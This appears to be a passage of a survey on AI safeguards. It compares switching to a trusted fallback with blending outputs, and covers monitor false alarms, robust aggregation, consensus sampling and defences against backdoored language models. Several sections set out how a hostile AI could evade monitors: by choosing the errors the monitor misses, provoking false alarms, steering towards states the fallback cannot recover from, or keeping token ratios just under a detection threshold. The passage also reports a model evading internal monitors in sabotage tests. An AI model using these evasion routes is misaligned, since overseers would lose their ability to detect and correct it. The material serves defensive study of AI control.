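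Designers can give a collision infinite cost instead. An algorithm with finite robustness then never chooses a forbidden position, as long as a permitted one exists. Christianson and colleagues adapt their method to such hard limits by moving any forbidden point the algorithm picks to the nearest permitted one. The consistency guarantee carries over only if the advice is always permitted. The monitor must also supply the permitted region before the algorithm acts.

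Convex function chasing leaves out the main danger in the car example, which is reaching a state from which the fallback can't recover. The theory lets the algorithm move to any position in a single round, with a penalty for the distance, but a car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from an obstacle, can't jump to a safe position. The theory's guarantees therefore can't replace a check that the fallback can still stop the car. They are more useful for choosing among actions that have already passed that check.

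Another problem with random mixtures is that their guarantees concern expected cost. A system that costs 10 in every run has the same expected cost as one that costs nothing in 99 percent of runs and 1,000 in the other 1 percent. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of the field, describes newer work that instead bounds a quantile of the cost ratio, such as the level that 95 percent of runs stay at or below. Such a bound doesn't rule out rare disasters either, since the second system's 95 percent level is zero.

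## Monitor errors and deliberate exploitation

The safety proofs for switches and gradual blends assume a monitor that detects every dangerous action. Engineers can nearly achieve this when a formula separates safe actions from unsafe ones, as in the car. For many other actions, such as the commands an AI gives to a computer, they have to use a monitor that is sometimes wrong. The best response to an alarm then depends on how often alarms are correct and whether the AI is trying to exploit the monitor's errors.

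### When most alarms are false

Suppose one in every 1,000 actions that an AI proposes is bad. The monitor flags 90 percent of the bad actions and 5 percent of the good ones. A bad action costs 100 if the system carries it out, and using the fallback costs 1. For 100,000 proposals, the numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
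| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged actions are bad, so a flagged action is bad with a probability of about 1.8 percent. The average cost of a flagged action is:

- 1.77 if the system lets it through
- 1.38 if a coin toss decides between the AI and the fallback
- 1 if the system switches to the fallback

Switching results in the smallest loss, although 98 percent of the switches follow false alarms. It is worthwhile whenever the probability that a flagged action is bad exceeds the ratio of the loss from using the fallback to the loss from a bad action. That ratio is 1 percent here.

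The example is close to that limit. If only one action in 10,000 were bad, a flagged action would have a 0.18 percent chance of being bad, and ignoring the alarm would be better than switching. Real problems can be at least this rare. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from deliberate tests.

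Designers can usually reduce false alarms only by accepting more misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a monitor that checks the riskier commands of a coding AI before they run. A fast first filter flags 8.5 percent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. A slower second check re-examines whatever the filter flags. Together they flag only 0.4 percent of harmless actions but miss 17 percent of dangerous ones. (The miss rates come from just 52 real cases.)

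With the example's losses and one-in-1,000 rate, the total loss per 100,000 actions would be about 9,200 for the first filter alone and about 2,200 for the two stages together. The second check is worth its extra misses as long as the loss from a bad action is less than about 780 times the loss from using the fallback. Above that ratio, the first filter alone is better, despite its many false alarms.

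### People who stop checking

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same kind of calculation for software that detects intruders in computer systems. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million events a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even if the detector catches all 20, only two-thirds of its alarms are real when the false alarm rate is one in 100,000, and only about 2 percent are real when the rate is one in 1,000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most detectors still had false alarm rates of around one in 100.

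Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor because a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will soon ignore every alarm. An automatic switch keeps responding to alarms, so it can be worthwhile even with a share of false alarms that no person would tolerate.

People can be much worse than an automatic monitor at stopping dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked with a coding AI that kept asking for permission to run commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused the dangerous command, while the automatic monitor blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

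A system can also wait for several alarms before taking a drastic step. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such policies. Suppose one session in 1,000 is bad throughout, and the monitor flags 90 percent of the actions in bad sessions and 5 percent in good ones. Each alarm multiplies the odds that the session is bad by 0.9/0.05 = 18. The probability rises to 1.8 percent after one alarm, 24 percent after two in a row and 85 percent after three.

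This assumes that false alarms are independent, but they tend to cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a monitor that looks for AI agents leaking information, with its threshold set to flag 5 percent of harmless calls. If flags had been independent, about 69 percent of harmless episodes would have had at least one, but only 59 percent did. The false alarms were therefore concentrated in fewer episodes, so a second or third alarm in the same episode is weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

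### Tossing a coin over a flagged action

A coin toss may look like a sensible compromise when most alarms are false. Let p be the probability that a flagged action is bad, C the cost of a bad action and c the cost of the fallback. If the system follows the AI with probability λ, the expected loss is:

L(λ) = λ·p·C + (1 − λ)·c

In the example this is 1 + 0.77λ. The graph is a straight line, so its lowest point is always at one end, and no intermediate weight can do better. If p·C is greater than c, the system should always switch, and if it is smaller, the system should always let the action through.

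Being unsure about p doesn't change this. If p is equally likely to be 0.5 percent or 3 percent, letting the action through has an expected loss of 1.75, and switching still has a loss of 1. Tossing a coin to choose between them reduces the chance of being completely wrong about the response, but its expected loss is 1.375.

The argument assumes that the AI's behaviour doesn't depend on λ. Random mixtures did better than deterministic switches in the online problems because every jump between positions carried a penalty and a worst-case sequence of requests could exploit a predictable switcher. Here, unpredictability doesn't help even against a hostile AI, because switching to the fallback limits the loss to 1 per flagged action whatever the AI proposes. If the AI makes every flagged action a bad one, a random mixture has an average loss of 1 + 99λ per flagged action, or 50.5 with a fair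 coin.

### When an average beats both controllers

Averaging two numbers can cancel their errors. Suppose the best setting for a heater is 10 kilowatts, the AI proposes 14, and the fallback proposes 8. If the loss is the square of the error, the AI's setting has a loss of 16 and the fallback's has a loss of 4. The average of the two settings is 11, which has a loss of 1.

For squared errors, *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the exact relationship:

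loss of the blend = expected loss of a random mixture − spread of the proposals

The random mixture uses the same weights as the blend, and the spread is the weighted average of the squared distances from the proposals to the blend. Here, choosing between the proposals with a fair coin would give an average loss of 10. Each proposal is 3 away from the blend, so the spread is 9 and the blend's loss is 10 − 9 = 1. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the formula to many other kinds of loss.

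If the loss is convex, a blend therefore never has a higher loss than the random mixture with the same weights. *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) adds that a blend always does better than its worst member. A blend doesn't always beat its best member, though. If the fallback had proposed 12 kilowatts instead of 8, both errors would be in the same direction. The blend would be 13 kilowatts and its loss would be 9, more than twice the loss of the fallback alone.

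The monitor's false alarms strengthen the case for blending. Suppose the AI is exactly right on 98.23 percent of flagged actions, and 20 units too high or too low on the rest. The fallback is always 2 units too high or too low. If the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, the average squared errors are:

- AI alone: 0.0177 × 20² = 7.1
- Fallback alone: 2² = 4
- Best blend, with λ = 0.36: 2.6

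A hard switch throws away the untrusted AI's proposal, which is usually perfect, while the blend uses it to reduce the fallback's error. Economists find similar benefits when they combine forecasts. *From Many Models, One* (2025) notes that a combined forecast may outperform the best individual one, and that equal weights often do better than carefully calculated ones.

The benefit isn't guaranteed when the loss isn't convex, as with the two routes round the post.

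### An AI that chooses its own errors

A detection rate of 90 percent is an average over the errors in some test. Suppose there are ten kinds of bad action, and the monitor catches 99 percent of nine of them but only 9 percent of the tenth. If an honest AI makes all ten kinds of error equally often, the monitor catches 90 percent of them. If a hostile AI discovers the weakness and takes only the tenth kind of action, the monitor catches 9 percent. The monitor's false alarm rate hasn't changed, and nothing in the original test would reveal the problem.

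Engineers can search for such weak spots before an adversary does. In a two-week trial that Anthropic describes, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave its monitor more information about the computer systems it was protecting, and the overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence that the improvement was general, but a team of people had still thought of the attacks in advance.

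Hostility also changes what a small weight means. If the system follows a bad source with a probability of only 10 percent at each flagged step, the probability of at least one bad action in 20 steps is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

This assumes the source proposes a bad action every time. With the honest but fallible AI from the first example, whose flagged actions are bad 1.8 percent of the time, the probability would be about 3.5 percent. Against the hostile source, even a 1 percent weight gives an 18 percent chance of a bad action over 20 steps. To keep the chance below 1 percent, the weight must be about 0.05 percent, which is practically the same as a hard switch.

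A single toss for all 20 steps would keep the chance at 10 percent, but the source would control every step in the runs where it was picked. If one bad action does most of the damage, the single toss is better. If the damage adds up from step to step, the expected total is the same either way.

### Why a median needs a third source

In a blend, a hostile source affects every step, and its influence has no limit unless its proposals are capped. Researchers have studied this problem in distributed machine learning, where many computers each propose a change to a model and a server combines the proposals. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single hostile computer can make a weighted average equal any value, unless its weight is zero. Reducing its weight doesn't prevent this, because the computer can send a more extreme number to compensate.

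A cap on proposals limits the damage, as in the car, but hostile proposals don't have to be extreme to do harm. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, trained a program to recognise handwritten digits on 40 simulated computers. Two of the computers learned from false labels, with 0 replaced by 9, 1 by 8 and so on. Their proposals were of ordinary size, but accuracy fell from 88.0 to 76.8 percent when the server averaged all the proposals.

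Accuracy was 87.2 percent with a median instead of an average. The median is the middle value, so an extreme input counts for no more than a moderate one. Suppose four honest programs propose braking at 5, 5.2, 5.5 and 6 m/s², and a fifth proposes accelerating at 100. The average is an acceleration of about 16 m/s², while the median is braking at 5.2. The median stays between the lowest and highest honest values as long as the hostile programs are a minority.

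Yin and colleagues also tested a *trimmed mean*, which discards a set share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. It scored 86.9 percent in the same test. In another test, with a neural network and one bad computer out of ten, the trimmed mean scored 90.7 percent, the median 87.4 percent and the plain average 77.3 percent.

Neither the median nor the trimmed mean helps when the only sources are an AI and a fallback, because the median of two numbers is their average and trimming both ends leaves nothing. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) states that if f of n sources are hostile and nobody knows which, the sources can be combined robustly only if n is greater than 2f. Tolerating one hostile source therefore takes at least three sources in total.

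Even with enough sources, some error is unavoidable. Bareilles and colleagues measure it as the squared distance between the result and the average of the honest values, divided by the variance of those values. For any method, the worst-case ratio is at least f/(n − 2f), where n is the number of sources and f is the number that are hostile. With five sources, this lower bound is 1/3 if one is hostile and 2 if two are.

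Taking the median of each number separately can also turn correct plans from honest sources into a faulty one, much as mixing two plans valve by valve did. For example, a tank may have three outlet valves, exactly one of which must be open. If three honest programs each choose a different valve to open, the median setting for every valve is closed.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that if a server could identify a hostile computer, it could cancel that computer's influence by setting its weight to zero. A safeguard with a trusted fallback already has this information, which a hard switch uses and a blend with a fixed weight does not.

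### Keeping only what several sources would produce

*Consensus sampling* extends the idea of the median to outputs that cannot be averaged, such as texts, images or commands. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, designed it for cases in which some sources are safe but nobody knows which. It needs each source's probability of producing any given output. The designer sets s, the number of sources assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. The method works as follows:

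1. It picks one of the sources at random and draws an output from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each source would have produced this output.
3. It divides the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all of them.
4. It accepts the output with a probability equal to this ratio.
5. If it rejects the output, it starts again. After R rejections it abstains, which means that it returns nothing.

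An output that only one source would produce has a low ratio, so the method usually rejects it. The chance of drawing a particular output is its average probability across all the sources. Multiplying this by the ratio gives the average of the s lowest probabilities, which is the chance of returning that output in any one attempt. Over R attempts, the chance of returning a bad output is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest sources. The bound holds for any definition of "bad", so the method doesn't need a monitor that can recognise bad outputs.

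Suppose two sources can each produce either a good output or a bad one. The first produces the bad output with probability 0.001 and the second with probability 0.5. Choosing between the sources at random, with equal probability, returns the bad output about 25 percent of the time.

With s = 1, consensus sampling uses the lower of the two probabilities. If it draws the bad output, it accepts it with a probability of 0.001/0.2505, or 0.4 percent. It accepts the good output with a probability of 0.5/0.7495, or 67 percent. Each attempt therefore returns the bad output with probability 0.001, the good one with probability 0.5, and nothing with probability 0.499. The results for different values of R are:

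| Maximum attempts (R) | Bad output | Upper bound on bad output | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 49.9% |
| 2 | 0.15% | 0.2% | 24.9% |
| 5 | 0.19% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.20% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The first source alone would have returned the bad output only 0.1 percent of the time and never abstained. If engineers know which source to trust, consensus sampling is no safer than switching to that source. Its advantage is that it gives nearly the same protection when they don't know.

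The method also requires the safe sources to give reasonable probabilities to some of the same outputs. This overlap is easy to get for a yes-or-no decision but can be tiny for long texts, because two honest writers rarely choose the same words. Restricting the system to shared outputs removes ideas that only the more capable source would have had. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a lone "genius" could also be the malicious source.

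With s = 1, a hostile source can force the method to abstain every time by assigning zero probability to everything the honest source might produce. With two sources, setting s = 2 removes the protection, because the ratio is always 1 and the method becomes an even random mixture. A designer with only an AI and a fallback has to choose between these two weaknesses.

A third source helps if two of the three are safe. If the overlap between the two safe sources is at least 0.2, the probability that the method abstains after R attempts is at most 0.9ᴿ, whatever the hostile source does. Bringing that limit below 1 percent would take 44 attempts, and the upper bound on risk would then be 44 times the average risk of the safe sources.

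Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on a danger that no one can detect by looking at the output. Two sources generated ordinary images, while the third hid a made-up credit card number in images that looked just as ordinary. An even mixture of the three would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 returned no such images for 30 prompts. It abstained on 37 percent of the prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four.

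This test used only 30 prompts, so the true rate of bad images could be as high as 12 percent. The hostile source was also an easy opponent, because it gave its own image a probability of 1, which made the disagreement obvious. The guarantee covers only one prompt at a time. A hostile source can influence each response by up to log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.6 bits when R is 5, and this influence adds up over many responses.

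In simulations in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), consensus sampling abstained 72 percent of the time when a minority of the sources were unsafe, and 83 percent when the unsafe sources colluded. The paper proposes a variant that never abstains. With colluding sources, the share of responses from safe sources rose from about 1 percent to 68 percent.

But the other 32 percent came from unsafe sources, compared with about 16 percent under the original method, which mostly abstained. The variant is therefore more useful, but it seems less safe when abstaining does no harm. There is less reason to force an answer if a trusted fallback can act whenever the method abstains.

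### Three ways to exploit a switch

A hard switch removes the AI's influence over flagged actions, so a hostile AI has to exploit the monitor, the fallback or the handover.

A monitor that judges each action separately can miss harm that builds up. If it allows any action with an expected loss below 1, then 1,000 allowed actions could have a total expected loss of almost 1,000. Lowering the threshold would cause more false alarms. A better defence is to keep a running total of expected loss and switch to the trusted fallback when it reaches a limit, such as 20. The monitor should also judge connected steps together, as Anthropic's monitor does when it treats a chain of commands as one action. The car doesn't need a running total for collisions, because its position and speed already reflect everything the AI has done, but a total is needed for harms that don't show up in the measured state,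 such as leaked information.

A hostile AI can also provoke false alarms so that the system keeps using the weaker fallback. In the first example, the fallback acts on about 5 percent of proposals. If every proposal triggered an alarm, the system would use the fallback about 20 times as often, with a loss of 1 each time. Relaxing the monitor in response would reward the AI for provoking alarms. Designers can instead improve the fallback, or set a number of alarms after which a person investigates or the system stops using the AI. Anthropic's coding system normally lets the AI try another approach after a block, but stops it after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The system then asks a person to decide, or ends the process if nobody is available.

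Such a limit works only if false alarms are rare. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, an honest AI would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 checked actions on average. At the first filter's rate of 8.5 percent, it would reach 20 after about 235. *Pre-Crime for Agents* also considers requiring two different monitors to agree before the system halts. This reduces false alarms but makes missed bad actions more likely, since a bad action then has to get past only one monitor.

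The person who takes over must also judge reliably, and the paid testers were much less reliable than the monitor. People might look more carefully after a warning about repeated blocks, but that experiment didn't test this.

The most dangerous weakness is a handover in a state from which the fallback cannot recover. Suppose the fallback fails from one in 1,000 of the states that the monitor considers recoverable. An honest AI may almost never reach such a state, but a hostile one could steer towards it. Testing the fallback from random starting points measures the risk of accidental failure but is little help in estimating the risk of deliberate exploitation. Against a hostile AI, engineers need an analysis that covers every permitted state, with a margin for delays and errors in the model. With a stored plan, as in Black-Box Simplex, the system also never depends on the fallback finding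 a way to recover after the handover.

### Pressure on blends and corrections

Even if the safeguards described earlier keep a blend safe, a hostile AI can still make the machine work badly while its output has some weight in the blend, for example by braking unnecessarily.

When a monitor makes only the smallest correction needed, a hostile AI can exploit it by repeatedly proposing forbidden actions. Each time, the monitor will choose the permitted action closest to the proposed one. This keeps the machine near the limit of what is allowed, where a small error in the model matters most.

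One defence is to correct each action to a point slightly inside the permitted region, as Krasowski and colleagues suggest for other reasons. Another is to count the corrections and give the trusted fallback full control when there are too many. An honest AI that makes an occasional mistake then gets a mild correction, while one that pushes against the limit at every step is soon replaced. The threshold has to allow for harmless habits, because a strict one would also have replaced the docking agents that relied on the safeguard to hold them back.

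## Mixing and switching in language models

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Finished texts have no average, but engineers can still bring in a second model at several points:

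- They can combine the two models' scores or probabilities before picking each token.
- They can let the untrusted model write and replace only the tokens that look suspicious.
- They can send the whole request to the other model.

### Two ways to average

Suppose an attacker has tampered with a large model so that, at some point in a reply, it gives an insulting word a 90 percent probability and a polite word 10 percent. A clean model gives the insulting word 0.1 percent and the polite word 99.9 percent.

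Averaging the probabilities with equal weights gives the insult a probability of about 45 percent. This is a random mixture, equivalent to tossing a coin for each token to decide which model to sample it from.

Averaging the logits works differently. It multiplies the two probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p ∝ p_untrusted^λ · p_trusted^(1−λ)

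With λ = 0.5, the insult gets √(0.9 × 0.001) = 0.030 and the polite word gets √(0.1 × 0.999) = 0.316, so the insult's probability is 8.7 percent after normalization. A token needs support from both models, so the clean model can nearly veto a token by giving it a very low probability.

A hostile model can use the same effect. If it gives the polite word a probability of one in a million, averaging the logits raises the insult's probability to 97 percent. Averaging the probabilities keeps it at about 50 percent, because no model can give a token more than 100 percent. Averaging logits therefore works better with a model that has some bad habits than with one that chooses its outputs to defeat the blend. Much the same is true of averaging accelerations without a cap.

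### A large model and a small clean one

Developers train large models on more text than anyone can check. They could check a small collection thoroughly, but it would be enough only for a small model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model*, combined the two kinds of model by averaging their logits:

z = λ·z_large + (1 − λ)·z_small

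Training a small model on checked text was beyond the scope of their study, so they contaminated large models themselves and treated smaller, unaltered ones as clean. In one test, they trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 300 questions and phrases with insulting answers. The clean model was the 7-billion-parameter version. The insult score in the table counts tokens that match the planted answers:

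| Weight on the large model (λ) | Insult score | Predicting a passage's last word | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62.9 | 76.3% | 40.3% |
| 0.8 | 59.1 | 77.0% | 38.9% |
| 0.6 | 43.5 | 77.1% | 36.3% |
| 0.4 | 9.9 | 76.8% | 35.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 76.2% | 30.7% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 74.9% | 27.0% |

Giving the clean model a weight of 20 percent lowered the insult score by only 6 percent, while a weight of 60 percent lowered it by 84 percent. At 60 percent, accuracy on logic questions dropped by 5 points, more than a third of the gap between the two models. On last-word prediction, the blend did slightly better than either model alone, probably because the models made different mistakes.

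The method worked sooner on memorised code. The researchers trained a coding model on 300 unusual functions and measured how often it reproduced eight or more tokens in a row. With λ = 0.6, such copying fell by 87 percent, while copied runs of four tokens fell by only 54 percent. The share of programming problems the model solved at the first attempt fell from 34.5 to 32.2 percent.

Quality fell more when the clean model was much weaker. To keep a model of 2.8 billion parameters from leaking planted passwords, addresses and other private data, Li and colleagues paired it with a clean model of 160 million. They needed a λ of 0.2 to cut the leaks by 85 percent, and this lowered accuracy from 84 to 73 percent on science questions and from 62 to 44 percent on last-word prediction. With more random token sampling, the same λ only halved the leaks.

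They also tried a hard switch, in which the large model wrote the first two tokens and the small one wrote the rest. Eight-token runs copied from the insults almost disappeared, and the benchmark scores stayed about as high as the large model's. But several of these benchmarks need only a word or a choice between options, which the first two tokens can largely determine, so the scores are weak evidence of the quality of a long answer written mostly by the small model.

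### Replacing only the suspicious tokens

*CLEANGEN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence against *backdoors*. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding examples to a model's training data that pair a certain word or phrase, the trigger, with an output the attacker chose. The model behaves normally unless a request contains the trigger.

A backdoored model usually gives the attacker's text a much higher probability than other models do. CleanGen uses this difference as its monitor:

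1. The suspect model writes the next four tokens.
2. A second model, the *reference model*, calculates the probability it would have given each of them.
3. For each token, the software divides the suspect model's probability by the reference model's.
4. If the ratio is 20 or more, the software discards that token and any after it, and the reference model picks a replacement.
5. The suspect model continues from there.

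If the suspect model gives a token a probability of 90 percent and the reference model gives it 0.1 percent, the ratio is 900 and CleanGen replaces the token. If the reference model gives it 6 percent, the ratio is 15 and the token stays.

The researchers tested five published attacks on models of about 7 billion parameters. The quality scores come from MT-Bench, a test that rates answers out of 10:

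| What the backdoor does | Attack success without CleanGen | With CleanGen | Quality without | Quality with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slants opinions | 35% | 2% | 5.08 | 5.11 |
| Inserts a line of code | 45% | 0% | 5.02 | 5.14 |
| Promotes a brand | 20% | 0% | 6.10 | 6.09 |
| Gives harmful answers over several turns | 65% | 2% | 6.31 | 6.30 |
| Gives harmful answers in one turn | 77% | 3% | 5.81 | 5.77 |

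On harmless requests, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5 percent of the tokens, which explains why it hardly affected quality. Pruning and retraining the suspect models also stopped most of the attacks but lowered their quality scores by 0.9 to 2.3 points.

CleanGen made generating a token take 1.3 times as long on average. Checking each token separately raised this to 1.85 times. Checking 20 at a time raised it to 1.93 times, because replacing one token then wasted up to 19 others.

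With CleanGen, attacks succeeded at most 5 percent of the time even when the reference model had a backdoor from a different attacker. The method can fail if the same attacker has poisoned both models, since both may then favour the planted text. Two models trained on the same web pages could easily share such a weakness.

An untrusted model that could adapt to the threshold could also evade it by keeping the ratio for each token below 20. For example, if it wrote four tokens that were each 15 times as likely as under the reference model, no single token would reach the threshold, but the whole sequence would be 15⁴, or about 50,000, times as likely. The tested backdoors did not adapt in this way.

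### What the two results allow one to compare

The studies used different models, attacks and measures, so only a rough comparison is possible:

| | Averaged logits, Llama 2, λ = 0.4 | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the attacker's text | 84% lower insult score | 94–100% fewer successful attacks |
| Quality | 5 points lower on logic questions, up to 1 point lower on the other tests | At most 0.04 points lower out of 10 |
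| Computing | Both models process every token | 30% more time per token on average |

CleanGen kept more of the large model's ability because it did not change most tokens. In the terms used for machines, it is a hard switch that lasts for one token, while averaging with a constant weight affects every token whether or not anything is wrong. CleanGen's advantage depends on its monitor, however, which misses planted text to which the reference model also assigns a fairly high probability.

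Both methods need models that divide text into the same tokens, which limits the choice of trusted model. They also need access to the models' probabilities.

### A weight that changes with every token

More recent work needs neither a second trusted model nor a fixed weight. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) protects models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. A backdoor in a chip is especially serious because nobody can patch the chip after it is made.

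Their method assumes that attackers hide triggers in phrases that don't affect what the chip does. In the request "provide a security 8-bit counter", for example, the trigger might be "security". A small model reduces the request to "8-bit counter". The suspect model then processes both versions, and the software blends the two sets of logits:

z = z_short + w·(z_full − z_short), where w = e^(−1.5·D)

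Here w is the weight on the full request, and D measures how far the two sets of logits differ across the vocabulary. The full request gets a weight of 86 percent if D is 0.1 and 5 percent if D is 2. Like the regulation functions for drones, the rule intervenes gradually, but it depends on how much the logits differ instead of on the distance from danger.

In tests with three coding models and three attacks, average attack success fell from about 89 percent to 2.2 percent on one benchmark and from about 93 percent to 1.4 percent on another. On the first benchmark, the share of correct designs was at least as high as for models without a backdoor. The largest reported gain in that share, almost 9 percentage points for one model, is doubtful because some of that model's figures don't match a whole number of the benchmark's 156 tasks.

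Yang and colleagues also derive a limit on what any trigger of this kind can achieve. A stronger trigger changes the logits more, which increases D and lowers w, so the remaining push should never exceed about 0.25. In the proof, they assume that D is as large as the push, but the formula for D averages over the vocabulary. If a trigger raised the logit of one token out of 32,000 by 10, D would be only 0.056 and w would still be 92 percent. The limit therefore doesn't cover an attack that changes the logits of very few tokens.

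The method also fails if the trigger is part of the chip's actual requirements, such as "8-bit", or if the model misbehaves without any trigger. In the second case, both versions of the request would produce bad output, so blending them would not help. Consensus sampling could still help in that case, but only if it included other sources that are safe.

### Rerouting whole requests

The switching that AI companies describe to their customers works on whole requests, not tokens. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it could not rule out as a serious cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that monitors send some suspicious traffic to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no figure, and it acknowledged that legitimate work might trigger the switch.

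OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a monitor with two stages. A fast program picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower model decides whether it is dangerous. OpenAI tested the slower model on deliberately difficult examples:

| | Dangerous cases caught | Flagged cases that were dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

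Most flags in this test were false alarms. It included borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary users run into false alarms. The monitor also missed some attacks. In about ten hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a single message format that could get round it, though not reliably at the first attempt.

False alarms are hard to avoid because the same request can serve opposite purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to find vulnerabilities in code, which could help someone repair the code or attack it. OpenAI lets users verify their identity to keep access to the stronger model for this kind of work.

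At first, OpenAI notified users of rerouted requests only in a test version of one program, with notices in other programs to follow. For its later GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI says that a user whose request is flagged instead waits for an additional check and may be able to retry with the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, but that this feature never changes models silently. For developers who connect their own software to its cybersecurity models, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes error messages and temporary loss of access instead of a fallback.

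Anthropic uses fallbacks more widely. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, a figure that includes both correct and false alarms. Anthropic had made the safeguards broad so that it could release the model sooner, and at first they blocked almost all biology questions.

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology monitor to allow more harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in testing. This suggests that most of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary, at least by the company's later standard.

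Two help pages, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, set out the current fallbacks:

| Model in use | Offensive cybersecurity | Sensitive biology | Building advanced language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
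| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

Anthropic's apps notify the user of the switch and label which model answered. The weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Developers using Anthropic's API have to set up fallbacks themselves. Attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning get no fallback.

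The monitors check files, web pages and search results as well as the user's messages, so text the user didn't write can cause a switch. Someone might therefore plant suspicious text on a web page to force users onto a weaker model.

Anthropic also tried a partial override without telling users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 initially gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers objected that they could not tell whether an answer was the model's best. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. A complete switch is easier to disclose because the system can name the model that wrote the answer.

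### Misuse by people and misconduct by models

These fallbacks mainly protect against people who want to misuse a capable model. The monitor checks for dangerous topics, and the fallback is safer because it has less knowledge of them. Nobody has verified Opus 4.8 the way engineers verify a braking program. Anthropic found similarly low levels of misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.8 and the model underlying Fable 5.

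The results are therefore weak evidence about a model with aims of its own. Such a model could do harm while working on an innocent request that no topic monitor would flag, such as repairing a payroll program. A low fallback rate would then be no evidence that the model rarely misbehaved. Research on AI control protocols covers how a system can defer to a trusted model when the stronger one may be adversarial.

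OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a separate safeguard for GPT-6 Astra's own conduct, in which monitors check the model's reasoning and actions for anything unauthorised. If they flag a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the system may ask the user to review the action before it continues. In other settings, such as developers' own software, the task stops, and a weaker model doesn't take over in either case.

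OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that this monitoring covers all use of Astra with tools outside the company. It also reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers instructed it to carry out sabotage. The company has seen fewer violations of security limits from Astra than from its predecessor, so the tests show what the model can do when instructed, not what it usually does. The results still matter because any system that switches to a trusted fallback relies on a monitor to trigger the switch.

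### Taking over a half-finished task

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by editing files and running programs. If a monitor blocks a model's answer to a single question, the fallback can start again from the question, but a fallback that takes over from an agent may have to deal with changes the agent has already made.

Suppose an agent is converting 10,000 customer records to a new format, and after 6,000 an alarm triggers a switch to a weaker trusted model. Stopping there would leave the company with records in two formats, and its website may not be able to read both. The trusted model has to finish the conversion or undo it, and either way it must work out which records have changed. It could restore the old records from a complete backup, but without one it may be unable to recover.

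Engineers can prepare for this by requiring a tested way to undo each change before the agent makes it. The undo procedure serves the same purpose as the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex. Some steps, such as sending an email or publishing a password, can't be undone, so the monitor has to check them beforehand.

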